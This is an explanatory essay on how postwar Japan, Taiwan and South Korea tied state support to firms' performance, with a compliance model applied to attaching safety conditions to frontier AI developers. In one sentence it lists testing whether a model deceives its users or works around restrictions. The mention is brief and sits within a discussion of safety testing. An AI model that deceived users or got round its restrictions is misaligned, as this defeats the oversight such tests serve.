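# Developmental States' Bargains with Firms and What They Imply for Frontier AI Safety

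## Developmental states, conditional support and AI safety: the basic ideas

A developmental state makes industrial growth its main aim and steers private firms towards it through a capable bureaucracy. Scholars use the term mostly for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in the decades after the Second World War, when all three grew from poor or war-damaged economies into major producers of steel, ships and electronics. Their governments gave chosen firms cheap credit, licences and protection from foreign competitors. In the successful cases, officials could also withdraw this support from firms that missed their targets.

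The bargain matters for artificial intelligence because governments have things that AI developers want, such as land, public contracts, capital and compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models). Many of these governments also worry that the most capable models could do serious harm. If a ministry could get manufacturers to export in return for credit, a government might get AI developers to test and secure their models in return for support. This depends on how the older bargains worked and on whether a state can bargain for safety at all.

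### What makes a state developmental

The American political scientist Chalmers Johnson coined the term "developmental state" in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a study of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). Johnson points out that every state intervenes in its economy, so the useful question is how and for what purpose. A regulatory or "market-rational" state, such as the United States, sets the rules of competition and leaves the outcome to firms. American antitrust law, for example, deals with how large a firm may grow, but not with which industries the country should have. A developmental or "plan-rational" state chooses the industries, and people judge its officials by results. Johnson distinguishes this from Soviet planning, where state ownership had become an end in itself, regardless of any evidence of failure. Johnson considered the Department of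 Defense the closest American equivalent of MITI.

Johnson explains who did the steering, but says less about why the firms that received public money did not simply waste it, as firms in many other countries did. The economist Alice Amsden took up that question in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989). India and Turkey also subsidised and protected their industries, but largely without requiring anything in return, whereas South Korea, Japan and Taiwan set performance standards in exchange. Amsden calls this "discipline", meaning that the state penalises poor performers and rewards only good ones.

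In bargains of this kind, called conditional support, the state gives a firm something of value and can withhold it if the firm does not do as agreed. A performance condition is a measurable result, such as a volume of exports, that the firm must reach to keep the support.

Amsden's evidence comes from almost ten years of research inside more than thirty large Korean businesses and a group of small Taiwanese machine-tool makers. In *East Asia's Challenge* (The American Prospect, 1990), Amsden writes that corruption was pervasive in the allocation of subsidies and that no firm in either country grew big without staunchly supporting the government. Amsden claims that poor performers generally lost out all the same, so a state can apparently hold firms to a standard even after choosing them for bad reasons.

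Many economists doubted that any of this mattered. Some argued that East Asia grew fast because its governments interfered very little. Others accepted that governments interfered, but argued that export subsidies cancelled out import protection, so firms faced roughly free-market prices. In *Governing the Market*, Wade (1990) responds with a distinction that can be checked industry by industry. A government leads the market when it takes the initiative on a product or technology and puts public resources behind it. It follows the market when it adopts a proposal from firms. Either can be big or small. Helping firms do what they would have done anyway is "small followership", and a believer in free markets can dismiss any amount of it as harmless and unimportant. The developmental state explains something only if officials changed what firms invested in. Even then, Wade adds, one must show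 separately that the change helped.

The debate has since shifted toward Wade's view. In 1993 the World Bank concluded that policies favouring particular industries had generally not worked in East Asia. Venugopalan, a former practitioner-in-residence at Harvard, describes how the Bank rejected its earlier advice in a 2026 report, which found that all 183 countries surveyed target at least one industry. The fact that these policies are widespread doesn't show that they work. Venugopalan also notes that the Bank gives governments more guidance on which policy tools to use than on how to write their agreements with firms.

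### Taiwan

Taiwan combined state ownership with conditional support for firms. Its government nationalised the banks, and when industrialisation began, large state enterprises produced over half of manufacturing value added. *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) describes how the government tied cheap credit and tax incentives to explicit export targets in the 1960s. In technology programmes, the state and the firm often owned the results jointly. Firms that took the help had to scale up production in Taiwan with local workers or risk losing all rights to the technology, according to *Regulating via Conditionality* (Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor, 2025).

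Taiwan's government also received support with conditions attached. American aid averaged about $600 million a year from 1951 to 1965 in 2016 dollars, the largest transfer per head in the world, and Washington tied a further large loan to goals in Taiwan's 1960 reform programme. *Escaping the periphery* (Wade, 2018) gives these figures and puts Taiwan's average income at about 20 per cent of the American level in 1970 and 80 per cent in 2010.

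Conditions on firms explain only part of that. Wade gives great weight to the aid, land reform, easy access to American customers and, above all, the threat from mainland China, which gave a ruling party with a corrupt past a strong reason to want industry that worked. In the Philippines, neither the local elite nor Washington saw a comparable danger, and aid money flowed into landlords' patronage networks. A government's willingness to discipline its friends may therefore depend on what it fears, which would make the method hard to copy where the government sees no such threat.

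### Embedded autonomy and capture

The sociologist Peter Evans gave a name in 1995 to the quality that a disciplining bureaucracy needs. Embedded autonomy describes a bureaucracy close enough to firms to know their business and independent enough to refuse them. Mazzucato and Rodrik set out the combinations in a small grid:

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low embeddedness** | Predatory state | Regulatory state that rules from above |
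| **High embeddedness** | Clientelist state, a tool of private interests | Developmental state |

The lower-left cell represents capture, in which an agency serves the firms it ought to direct or regulate. The usual worry is that closeness leads to capture, because officials who spend their days with an industry come to see things its way and may hope to work in it later. Mazzucato and Rodrik argue in reply that a state with no direction of its own is more exposed to capture, because it takes its agenda from business by default. They do not test this argument. Their paper aims to describe the variety of conditions and leaves the causal effects of those conditions to later research.

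The dilemma is severe in AI because officials learn much of what they know about the newest models from the companies that train them. A government can hardly write sensible conditions without working closely with those companies.

### What a condition can contain

Mazzucato and Rodrik define a condition strictly, as something a firm must do that the subsidy does not itself pay for and that the firm would normally regard as a cost. A subsidy for each unit exported has no condition, because a firm that exports more is responding to a price. Under this definition, paying an AI developer to do safety research would be a purchase, while giving it compute that it loses if it skips its safety tests would be conditional support.

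They then sort conditions along four dimensions. The first is the behaviour that the state targets. The state may want wide access to the product, as when AstraZeneca agreed to supply the Oxford Covid-19 vaccine without profit during the pandemic in return for British public money. It may want a share of the profits, or want the firm to reinvest them in research and training. It may also want to push the firm in a socially useful direction, which would include safety. For example, France required lower emissions per passenger and fewer domestic flights when it bailed out Air France (Mazzucato 2024, *Policy with a Purpose*).

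Terms can also be fixed or negotiated. The German public bank KfW lent money for energy-efficient buildings on fixed terms, at 0.75 per cent interest when the long-term rate was 2.68 per cent, and cancelled up to a quarter of the debt on a new building that met the standard. ScotWind, the Scottish programme that leases seabed for offshore wind farms, let applicants write their own commitments on local spending and revise them before signing. Under the spending rule, a developer loses the final lease only if it spends less than 25 per cent of what it promised. Negotiation suits a technology that officials understand poorly, but it lets the firm help set the standard it will be judged by.

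Sharing risks and rewards is a separate matter. Israel's research grants cover part of the cost of a risky project, and the firm pays royalties only if the product makes money. Such explicit reward-sharing is rare among the cases.

The last consideration is measurement, which covers whether the criteria are explicit, who checks them and when. KfW cancelled debt only after technical certification and site visits. Even measurable criteria depend on the people who apply them. Under Italy's Law 488/92, which subsidised investment in poor regions, officials ranked applicants on published criteria, paid in instalments and checked whether firms had met their targets. Venugopalan notes that clientelism and in some cases organised crime still compromised the scheme in practice.

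Governments can also attach too many conditions to their support. In *Industrial Policy Conditionality*, Schmitz complains that public debate nearly always focuses on too few conditions, when too many can make a policy fail just as surely. Mazzucato proposes setting the goal and leaving the means open. For example, a government could require a net-zero building and let the developer choose between timber and low-carbon concrete. This approach works when someone can inspect the finished building.

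### When a firm complies

A condition on paper changes nothing unless breaking it costs the firm more than keeping it. One can write this as the compliance inequality:

d × w × V ≥ C

V is the value to the firm of the support at stake, d is the probability that the state detects a breach, and w is the probability that it withdraws the support after detecting one. C is the added cost of complying, compared with what the firm would have done anyway.

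A firm that complies keeps the support and pays the cost, so it ends up with V − C. A firm that cheats avoids the cost but loses the support with probability d × w, so it ends up with (1 − d × w) × V on average. Complying is at least as good as cheating when V − C ≥ (1 − d × w) × V, which simplifies to the inequality above.

Suppose V = 100, d = 0.5 and w = 0.8. The support can then secure compliance that costs the firm up to 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40. Now suppose the firm grows so large, or so central to national plans, that no minister dares to punish it, and w falls to 0.1. The same support can then secure compliance that costs only up to 5, and even perfect detection would raise that figure only to 10. To get back to 40 by increasing support alone, the state would have to raise it to 800, which would probably make the firm even harder to punish. The inequality and these numbers are an illustration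 made for this text, and they leave out fines, reputation and the moral views of the firm's managers.

This simple formula helps to place the earlier arguments. Discipline in Amsden's sense is a high w, and Bulfone and colleagues likewise treat the effect of sanctions as dependent on the state's capacity to withdraw support. Embeddedness raises d, because officials who know the business notice more. Capture drives w towards zero. In Wade's small followership, C is zero, so the firm complies perfectly but the public gains nothing in return for its support. Since d and w cannot exceed 1, no condition can secure compliance that costs the firm more than V, and V may be low for a company with plenty of private capital.

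### Exports and safety as targets

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its safety practice is what it does to find and reduce serious risks. Before release, staff or hired specialists test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users or works around restrictions. The company guards the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them has the model. It may delay a release or limit who can use a model when test results cross a threshold. It reports incidents and may admit outside auditors. All of this takes skilled people and compute, but the delay may hurt the company most if a rival releases first.

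Exports were a convenient target for a state that wanted to discipline firms. Even modest export targets, in Amsden's words, provide "unambiguous, transparent standards" for judging whoever receives a subsidy. A foreign buyer with no reason to please the ministry has looked at the steel or the radio and paid for it, and the customs office has a record of the shipment. The state is therefore almost certain to detect a missed target, and checking costs it almost nothing. A firm can still cheat a little by selling abroad at a loss and recovering the money from protected customers at home, but it cannot do so for long without help. Exporting also earns revenue, so the cost of complying falls as the firm gets better at it.

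Safety cannot be judged by sales to foreign buyers, as export performance can. Its results are mainly harms that do not occur, so a year without an accident does little to show whether a developer was careful or lucky. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a careless developer has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year and a careful one has a 0.2 per cent chance. Ten years in a row without an accident would raise the odds that a developer is careful by a factor of only about 1.2. If an accident does happen, withdrawing support afterwards does little to make up for the harm.

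So the state has to attach its conditions to conduct, such as whether the company ran the tests, fixed the problems it found and let the auditors in. Inspectors can verify conduct only imperfectly. They can miss violations, and they can also wrongly fault a compliant firm. If the second error has probability f, the inequality becomes (d − f) × w × V ≥ C. With the earlier figures and f = 0.3, the support is enough to secure compliance that costs the firm up to 16, instead of up to 40. When inspectors cannot tell good practice from bad, d equals f and the support gives the firm no incentive to comply, however harshly the state punishes. Incident reports can also mislead, because the company that looks hardest for problems will have the most to report.

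Insulation in a German office block isn't exported either, but KfW could pay for it because engineers had an agreed way to measure a building's energy use. Agreed measures for the safety of a frontier model are still immature. Bulfone and colleagues see an advantage in what they call soft-coded conditions for industries in this position. A hard-coded condition requires a result or behaviour that officials can monitor directly, such as an export quota or a safety standard. A soft-coded condition changes how the firm is run or what it must disclose, for instance through independent directors or continuing access to information, so it may still work when nobody yet knows the right benchmark. They concede that soft-coded conditions are harder to enforce. In AI, it would probably make sense to use hard-coded conditions for security against theft and soft-coded ones for auditors' access.

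Johnson argues that plan-rational states are slow to notice harms that lie outside their chosen goal. Japan, for example, pressed on with rapid growth long after its environmental damage was common knowledge. But once such a state adopts the problem as a goal, Johnson argues, it commonly deals with it more effectively than a market-rational state would. A government that supports AI mainly to win a race should expect to be slow to notice harms outside that goal.

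The same four questions apply to every case, from Japan's industry ministry in 1949 to the American review of frontier models in 2026, so that the cases can be compared. Each question corresponds to a letter in the inequality: what the state gave (V), what it asked in return (C), how it checked (d), and what happened to firms that failed (w). The answers to the first two are often in a law or contract, but the other two require looking at what officials did when a firm fell short.

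## Japan, 1949 to the 1980s: foreign exchange, licences and administrative guidance

MITI opened in 1949, when Japan had too few dollars to buy the raw materials, fuel and machines it needed from abroad. For about fifteen years the ministry decided which firms could import many of these things. Johnson considered the law behind this power the most important tool of control MITI ever had. There is good evidence that MITI used the power to reward exporters, but much weaker evidence that it punished disobedient firms with it.

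### How a firm got its dollars

The foreign exchange law of December 1949 gave the government, the central bank and a few authorised banks control of all foreign currency. Firms wanted more dollars than the system could supply at the official rate of 360 yen, and a dollar cost more than 400 yen on the black market. Okazaki and Korenaga (1999), in *The Foreign Exchange Allocation Policy in Postwar Japan*, use the ministry's files to show how officials rationed foreign currency.

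MITI first estimated how much foreign currency Japan would earn from exports and American military purchases over the next half-year. It then drafted an import budget, which a council of ministers approved. Importers could buy some goods freely until the amount budgeted for the group ran out. For the rest, which came to include raw cotton, wool and iron ore, the budget set a separate limit for each good. MITI announced how it would share out that limit, firms applied, and each successful firm received a certificate that let it buy the currency within four months. In early 1954 the freely importable goods made up only 13 per cent of the budget.

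These certificates were valuable because the limits pushed up prices inside Japan. Okazaki and Korenaga estimate that in the mid-1950s raw wool, which carried no tariff, sold there for about 1.9 times its import cost, and a passenger car sold for about 2.8 times its import cost including the tariff. A firm with a certificate could keep the difference, which is V in the compliance inequality.

Wool shows most clearly what MITI asked in return. In early 1950 it allocated 30 per cent of the foreign currency for wool according to firms' past exports and the rest according to their spinning capacity. From August 1953 each firm received currency in advance for the exports it planned. Officials later adjusted the amount to match its actual exports, so a firm that fell short got less wool, and they gave extra currency to firms that met their plans.

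Okazaki and Korenaga also checked whether MITI kept to its rules. They compared the currency each firm received with its exports and capacity, for between 21 and 64 firms in each of fifteen half-year periods. Exports and capacity explained at least 93 per cent of the differences between firms in every period, so there was little room for favours, as MITI had planned. A former official recalled that members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, sent petitions every day, and that resisting them was one of the main parts of the job. A published formula made it easier to refuse. Discipline worked in this case because officials had given up most of their discretion, which kept w high even for firms with powerful friends.

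The rewards seem to have worked. Exports of wool yarn grew faster when the reward for exporting rose, while prices, incomes and cheap export credit had no clear effect. But this evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from few half-yearly figures and a rough measure of foreign demand.

The scheme also caused problems. The 1953 rules encouraged exports so strongly that wool ran short at home and foreign governments complained, and MITI weakened the rules in 1955. The capacity rule led firms to buy spinning machines just to qualify for more wool, which left the industry with too many machines. Shipbuilders that exported could import crude sugar and sell it to refiners at the high domestic price, so Japanese sugar buyers helped pay for ships sold abroad.

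### Technology, loans and councils

Firms also needed the ministry's permission to license foreign technology. Under a 1950 law on foreign capital, the government had to approve any long-term contract to pay royalties abroad before a firm could sign it. Officials could withhold approval until the royalty was lowered, or decide which firm got a new process first. The small company that later became Sony agreed to license the transistor from the American firm Western Electric in 1953, but had to wait until 1954 for permission to pay.

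Cheap credit came from the Japan Development Bank, which the government founded in 1951 and funded largely from postal savings. *Fund Allocation Policy in Postwar Japan* (Okazaki, 1998) finds that the government could steer long-term lending in the early 1950s because public money made up so much of it. By the mid-1950s, private funds had grown relative to public ones, and the government's influence over lending had shrunk.

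A loan also gives the state little control over a firm that can borrow elsewhere. Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, point out that more than a third of the bank's lending in the 1960s went to ocean shipping, on terms that subjected borrowers to government controls. Sanko Steamship disliked the terms, so it stopped taking the loans in the mid-1950s and raised money privately. Between 1964 and 1973 its market value rose from 3.6 billion to 514 billion yen, faster than that of any other firm in the industry.

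Officials and firms worked out many policies together in deliberation councils, advisory bodies that included executives, bankers, academics and journalists. The ministry usually chose the members and wrote the drafts, so officials could use a council to win agreement for a decision they had already made. Firms could also lead officials. When Japan's chemical makers switched from coal to oil in the 1960s, MITI's official plans adopted proposals that the industry had made earlier. In Wade's terms this was followership, and it is hard to say how much the plans changed what firms did.

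The councils and the ministry's bureaus also produced administrative guidance, meaning requests by officials that are not legally binding but that firms follow because the officials control other things they need. (American officials made informal requests of AI developers in 2026.) An official might ask a firm to delay a new plant, merge with a rival or cut production. Officials could use import budgets to back up a request to a whole industry. In March 1958, for example, steelmakers began cutting output under MITI's guidance, and the ministry reduced the foreign currency available for their raw materials to match.

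Scholars disagree about how readily MITI could use these powers against a single firm. The American legal scholar Frank Upham argued that MITI needed only to remind a disobedient oil company of its powers over imports or new plant. Miwa and Ramseyer reply that, as far as they know, MITI had never used its currency powers to enforce an unrelated policy before mid-1965. In cotton spinning, MITI enforced its own rules poorly. Firms could legally spin only on registered machines, but by 1961 hundreds of tiny firms, many using unregistered ones, produced nearly 15 per cent of the industry's output.

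### Liberalisation and the 1963 bill

Japan's trading partners tolerated its currency controls while the country was poor. By the late 1950s it was recovering fast, and foreign governments and the International Monetary Fund pressed it to open up. In 1960 the cabinet promised to free 80 per cent of imports within three years. *Assessing the Effects of Japanese Industrial Policy Change during the 1960s* (Kiyota and Okazaki, 2016) reports that the freely importable share rose from 41 per cent in July 1960 to almost 90 per cent by the end of 1962, and that the government abolished the currency budget in April 1964. The government raised some tariffs to soften the change, but a tariff protects every producer of a good, so an official cannot withdraw it from one firm that misbehaves.

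GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 1982 that the currency controls had been Japan's most powerful industrial policy tool until the mid-1960s. The government gave up its other tools more slowly. It began freeing most technology imports in 1968, and in 1980 a revised law allowed in principle the foreign transactions that the old law had in principle prohibited.

MITI expected the loss and tried to find a replacement. Its officials feared that Japanese manufacturers, including carmakers, were too small to survive against American companies. In 1961 they had proposed dividing the carmakers into three groups, each making its own kind of vehicle. The bill on designated industries, which the cabinet sent to the Diet in March 1963, would have given such plans a legal basis. It covered cars, special steels and petrochemicals. Government, industry and banks would have agreed on standards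 for mergers, investment and specialisation in each industry, and firms that followed them would have received loans, tax relief and some exemption from antitrust law.

The bill had little support outside the ministry. The banks did not want officials to have a say in their lending. Big business favoured cartels but wanted to run them itself, and the Fair Trade Commission, Japan's antitrust authority, objected to the exemptions. Honda, then a motorcycle maker, rushed to release its first small truck and sports car in 1963, partly because it feared the bill would close the car industry to newcomers. The ruling party did not push the bill, the Diet never voted on it, and it lapsed in 1964.

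MITI therefore had to rely on guidance just as it was losing the import controls that had given firms a reason to follow it. It could still encourage willing firms, such as Nissan and Prince, which merged with its support in 1966. But Honda stayed in the car business, and the carmakers never formed the three groups MITI wanted.

### Sumitomo Metal, 1965

The best-known test of guidance came a year after the bill failed, when MITI defended a production quota that the steel industry had set for itself. Demand for steel had fallen, and in July 1965 the six largest steelmakers agreed to hold production to 90 per cent of its level in the previous October to March. They took the agreement to MITI because they thought its backing would protect them from prosecution for price-fixing and bind each of them to the deal.

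Sumitomo Metal, one of the six, had invested heavily in new plant and exported more than its rivals, so it wanted the quota to cover only steel sold in Japan. It complied at first, but in November it announced that it would stop. On 19 November Sahashi Shigeru, MITI's top civil servant and a champion of the 1963 bill, said that the ministry would limit Sumitomo's imports of coking coal, which blast furnaces need. Most imports, including iron ore, were unrestricted by then. MITI could still limit coal imports only because the government was protecting coal miners, as the ruling party depended on votes from mining villages. Sumitomo replied that it would sue.

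Most scholars describe this as a victory for MITI. Johnson wrote that the ministry won, although Sumitomo got a larger export quota. In Upham's account, the company's president had to visit the other steelmakers and promise to cooperate. Miwa and Ramseyer read the newspapers of the time and concluded the opposite.

They first argue that the threat could do little harm. Sumitomo had two months' supply of coal in reserve and planned to make about 10 per cent more steel than its quota. If MITI gave it only enough coal for the quota, Sumitomo would use a tenth of a month's supply from the reserve each month, so the reserve would last twenty months. To empty it in six months, MITI would have had to cut the allocation by a third. Even then, Sumitomo said, it could import pig iron, which needed no permission. In the end MITI allocated all the coal Sumitomo needed for its quota. This could be called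 a mild sanction, since it left out the coal for the extra steel, but it was much less than Sahashi had threatened.

The settlement of January 1966 also largely favoured Sumitomo. The company had exceeded its quota by 88,000 tons in the last quarter of 1965, but 55,000 tons of that had been exported. The industry ignored the exports and deducted only the remaining 33,000 tons from Sumitomo's next quota. In August 1966 Sumitomo announced that it would not observe any limits that continued into October, and MITI ended them at the end of August. The ministry saved some face, because Sumitomo did give up the 33,000 tons and stayed in the scheme until the summer, but the figures support Miwa and Ramseyer's reading better than the older one.

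Their wider claim, that the Japanese government never tried to promote growth by intervening, is harder to accept. In the wool scheme, officials deliberately made a large change to what firms gained from exporting. But their account of Sumitomo fits other cases. The oil refiner Idemitsu defied a similar cartel in the same months, and MITI pleaded with it, made no threats and gave up the limits in September 1966. Three years later the ministry refused to let a trade group ship industrial equipment to fairs in Beijing and Shanghai, because the sale would have broken an agreement with the United States. The Tokyo District Court ruled the refusal illegal because the law let MITI block exports only for direct economic reasons. A firm willing to go to court could therefore expect w to be low whenever the ministry tried to use one power to enforce something else.

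### Retired officials and the oil cartel

Companies still had reasons to stay on good terms with MITI, and some employed its former officials. Senior civil servants in Japan usually retired in their early fifties, and many then took jobs in the industries they had overseen, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". By law, officials had to wait two years before joining a firm closely connected with their old post, unless the National Personnel Authority gave permission. Hirai Tomisaburō, a former MITI vice-minister, became president of Nippon Steel. Sumitomo Metal later hired another former vice-minister, Kumagai Yoshifumi, and made him president in 1978.

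After these moves, a former official could tell the company which requests the ministry really cared about and tell the ministry what the company could do. This is the closeness that Evans had in mind, and it probably raised d, because MITI could learn about a firm from somebody it trusted. But an official who hopes to join an industry has a reason not to punish it, and a younger official may find it awkward to refuse a former boss, both of which lower w. It is hard to tell from a single appointment which of these mattered more, because a company might hire an official for expertise, as a reward for past help, or to please a ministry that needed places for its retired staff. The problem became more serious when MITI's successor regulated the safety of nuclear power stations while also promoting them.

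Capture did not require jobs for officials, however. Steel firms had asked the ministry to enforce their own agreement, and oil refiners did the same on a larger scale. When Arab states cut their oil exports in the early 1970s, the refiners reduced output and fixed prices through their trade association, the Petroleum Federation. They designed the scheme with MITI and left the ministry to enforce it. This time MITI had some legal basis, because the Petroleum Industry Act of 1962 allowed it to review production plans and recommend output cuts and prices.

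Antitrust law had seldom prevented such arrangements. *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI*, a law review article, describes how the government weakened the law after the American occupation ended in 1952. The Diet repealed the ban on cartels in 1953 and passed further laws exempting particular industries, and officials used guidance to arrange cartels without any law. But the Fair Trade Commission did act against the oil companies, and the Ministry of Justice prosecuted them.

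In 1980 the Tokyo High Court convicted the companies of price-fixing, despite their plea that MITI had guided them. As Miwa and Ramseyer summarise the ruling, the firms could have ignored MITI's advice, which was not binding, and they had started the scheme themselves. The Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions in 1984. But in a separate case about the production limits, the High Court acquitted the Petroleum Federation because the people involved had reason to think that limits set under MITI's supervision were lawful.

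Consumers who sued the oil companies got very little. Multinational Monitor (1981) reported that courts in two cases accepted that a cartel had existed but awarded no damages, because the oil-exporting countries could have caused the price rise by themselves. A group of 343 Tokyo consumers then settled for part of its legal fees and a donation to a legal aid body.

After these rulings, a company could no longer assume that an informal request from MITI would protect it in court. That made guidance less attractive to firms that wanted official cover for a cartel, which had been its most willing users.

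### Did the support raise growth?

Whether MITI could change what firms did is a separate question from whether those changes made Japan richer. The best-known answer to the second question is discouraging. Beason and Weinstein (1993), in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (final version 1996), studied 13 broad industrial sectors over 35 years. They measured how much each sector received in cheap loans, subsidies, tax relief and protection from imports, compared with the average sector in the same year, and tested whether favoured sectors became more productive one year and five years later.

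They found that labour and capital moved towards the favoured sectors, but a disproportionate share of the support went to slow-growing sectors and to sectors with decreasing returns to scale, where doubling the inputs less than doubles the output. They found no evidence that the support raised productivity, and if anything the favoured sectors did worse. The result held when they repeated the test leaving out each sector in turn. Pinkovskiy (2008), in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*, ran a similar test on the 1990s. The main estimate implied that cutting a sector's tax rate by 5 percentage points relative to the average would add about 1 point to its productivity growth, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Pinkovskiy concludes that politics is a better explanation than growth for who got support.

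Scholars who credit MITI reply that a ministry may support a declining industry to slow its decline, in which case a link between support and slow growth is weak evidence of what the support did. Kiyota and Okazaki object that 13 sectors are too few, because MITI chose its targets at a much finer level, and that the policy changed completely in the early 1960s, in the middle of the period. The World Bank's 1993 report was sceptical about favouring particular industries but praised East Asian governments for running contests in which firms competed for support under clear rules. Okazaki and Korenaga see the wool scheme as such a contest. Beason and Weinstein measured how much support a sector received, not what its firms had to do to get it, so their result counts against MITI's choice of industries more than against conditional support.

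Kiyota and Okazaki's own test is more detailed, but it doesn't support MITI's reputation either. They followed 227 industries from 1960 to 1969 and compared each one before and after the government removed its import quota, allowing for the industry's own trend and for events that affected the whole economy. Output and employment fell after the quota ended, unless a tariff replaced it. Productivity per worker did not change. The quotas had apparently kept industries bigger without making them more efficient, although Kiyota and Okazaki had no data on individual firms and could not measure how well industries used their capital.

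*Industrial Policy Cuts Two Ways* (Kiyota and Okazaki, 2009) finds that policy between 1956 and 1964 did control how much cotton-spinning firms produced, despite the small producers outside the system, and kept the market stable. It also hindered the movement of resources away from less productive large firms. MITI had divided the market largely by the size of the firms already in it, which protected the large ones whether or not they were productive.

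## South Korea, 1961 to 1997: policy loans, export targets and bailouts

MITI's loans gave it little control over a firm like Sanko Steamship, which could raise money elsewhere, but South Korean firms rarely could. General Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in May 1961, and his government took over the commercial banks the same year. From the mid-1960s it used cheap credit to reward firms that exported. The government was strict about exports but much more lenient about debt, and by the 1980s the largest borrowers had become too big for it to let them fail.

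### Control of credit

*The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko, 2021) describes how Park's government used a law against illicit wealth to end private ownership of the banks. In the 1970s the state still held controlling stakes of 35 to 60 per cent in them. Firms also needed official approval to borrow abroad. A state-controlled bank guaranteed each approved loan, so the lender would be repaid even if the firm failed. Many firms that got neither bank credit nor foreign loans had to turn to illegal moneylenders.

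A policy loan is credit that the government directs to a chosen firm or sector, usually below the market interest rate. *Credit Policies* (Vittas and Cho, 1996) estimates that policy loans made up about half of all credit from Korean financial institutions in the 1970s. In 1965 the state had doubled interest rates at the banks it controlled. The higher rates drew deposits out of the informal market, so officials ended up directing more of the country's money than before, although many observers took the increase for a move towards free markets.

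Hong (1987), in *Export-Oriented Growth and Trade Patterns of Korea*, calculates the real interest rate borrowers paid, which is the rate after inflation. When it is negative, the money a firm repays buys less than the money it borrowed.

| Period | Real rate on one-year deposits (% a year) | Real rate on bank loans (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–64 | −10.7 | −7.3 |
| 1965–71 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| 1972–81 | −3.4 | −1.7 |

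Investment in manufacturing earned a real return of about 23 per cent a year in the 1970s, so a firm that borrowed at a real rate of minus 1.7 per cent gained about 24 per cent of the loan each year. Bank loans were roughly two-fifths of national income, and Hong therefore puts the total subsidy at 10 per cent of national income or more each year. This estimate is generous because it assumes that every loan earned the average return.

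Figures for individual firms also suggest that V, the value of the support, was large. Choi and Levchenko find that firms paid a real interest rate of only about 1 per cent on guaranteed foreign loans in the 1970s. Unofficial lenders charged a nominal 30 to 40 per cent, while inflation averaged 14.5 per cent. In a year when a firm took out guaranteed loans, the loans averaged 21 per cent of its sales. By a rough calculation, borrowing the same sum from unofficial lenders would have cost the firm an extra 3 to 5 per cent of its annual sales in interest each year until it repaid the loan.

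### Export targets

In 1965 Park began chairing a monthly export promotion meeting of ministers, the central bank governor, bankers, executives and trade associations. According to K-Developedia, an online archive of Korean development policy, they compared exports with targets and looked for solutions to problems. The National's *Hands-on approach that quickly took Korea from poverty to prosperity* describes the room falling silent when Park asked, "Why didn't it meet the target?" The meetings continued for fifteen years. Vittas and Cho compare the arrangement to one large company, with the government as head office, the banks as the treasury and industry as the production and marketing units.

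Export figures were easy to check, and the president's attendance at meetings with exporters made them hard to ignore. Exporters could also complain about a ministry in front of its minister, so officials learned whether a shortfall was the firm's fault or their own.

Exports grew from 5 per cent of GDP in 1963 to 28 per cent in 1973. That year Park set a target of $10 billion in annual exports by the early 1980s, and Korea reached it in 1977. The government also set thresholds for individual firms. In 1975 it created the status of general trading company, which brought cheap credit and other privileges. At first, a firm needed at least $50 million in annual exports to qualify.

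Exporters received more than loans. From 1965, according to K-Developedia, "wastage allowances" let them import more materials than they needed for their export orders. They could sell the surplus at a profit in Korea, where other firms faced import limits or high duties. Domestic buyers therefore helped to pay for exports, as in Japan's sugar scheme. An exporter could also issue a local letter of credit to its Korean suppliers, which gave them the same preferential loans, import licences and tax relief, even if they exported nothing themselves.

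Much of this support worked more like a price incentive than a condition in Mazzucato and Rodrik's strict sense. Hong classes short-term export credit as non-discretionary because officials did not choose who received it. A firm without export orders didn't qualify, so no official had to turn down a well-connected firm. Investment loans were discretionary, so someone had to decide whether a firm that had performed poorly should get more. Discretionary policy loans made up about 36 per cent of bank lending between 1967 and 1981.

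Vittas and Cho explain that credit makes such decisions enforceable because a lender can renew loans to firms that perform well and reduce or stop lending to those that perform badly or spend the money on something else. But they give no example of a Korean firm that lost its loans for missing an export target. Amsden's best-known example of discipline is Shinjin, which in the 1960s was a larger carmaker than Hyundai. When Shinjin could not cope with the oil shock and competition from Hyundai, the government, as its banker, transferred the company's holdings to the Daewoo group.

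The state punished Shinjin's owner but kept the factory, an unusual sanction that did the country much less economic harm than closing the factory would have. Shinjin failed commercially, so its case doesn't prove that officials enforced export targets on individual firms. Indian officials, by contrast, controlled industrial licences just as tightly but rarely made them conditional on firms' performance.

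### The heavy and chemical industry drive

In January 1973 Park announced a drive to build up steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Fear of a hostile neighbour motivated the policy, as in Taiwan. President Nixon had said in 1969 that America's Asian allies should be mainly responsible for their own defence, and by early 1971 the United States had withdrawn about a third of its soldiers from South Korea. In 1972 North Korea was spending about twice as much on its armed forces as South Korea was.

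South Korea could not yet build an arms industry. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) explains that planners therefore chose industries that supplied the materials and parts for weapons and could also export. They borrowed parts of the plan from Japan. Foreign lenders had doubted that such industries could succeed. In 1969 the World Bank helped block an early steel mill on the grounds that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel".

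The government's policy loans had longer repayment periods than ordinary loans and interest rates about 5 percentage points lower. Favoured industries could choose between a five-year tax holiday, a tax credit for machinery and faster depreciation. *Manufacturing Revolutions* cites an estimate that "key industries" were also exempted from 80 per cent of their import tariffs on average. Choi and Levchenko count 369 guaranteed foreign loans to manufacturers between 1973 and 1979, worth a total of 17 per cent of the country's 1972 GDP. Most of the subsidies went to firms in new or enlarged industrial complexes in the south-east, far from the North Korean border.

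This also changed the bargain between the government and firms. Before 1973, the government had given export incentives to every industry on roughly equal terms, so firms had to export before they received support. After that, officials chose the industries, and often the firms, before there was much performance to judge. A shipyard, for example, takes years to build, and during that time the ministry financing it has no export record to check.

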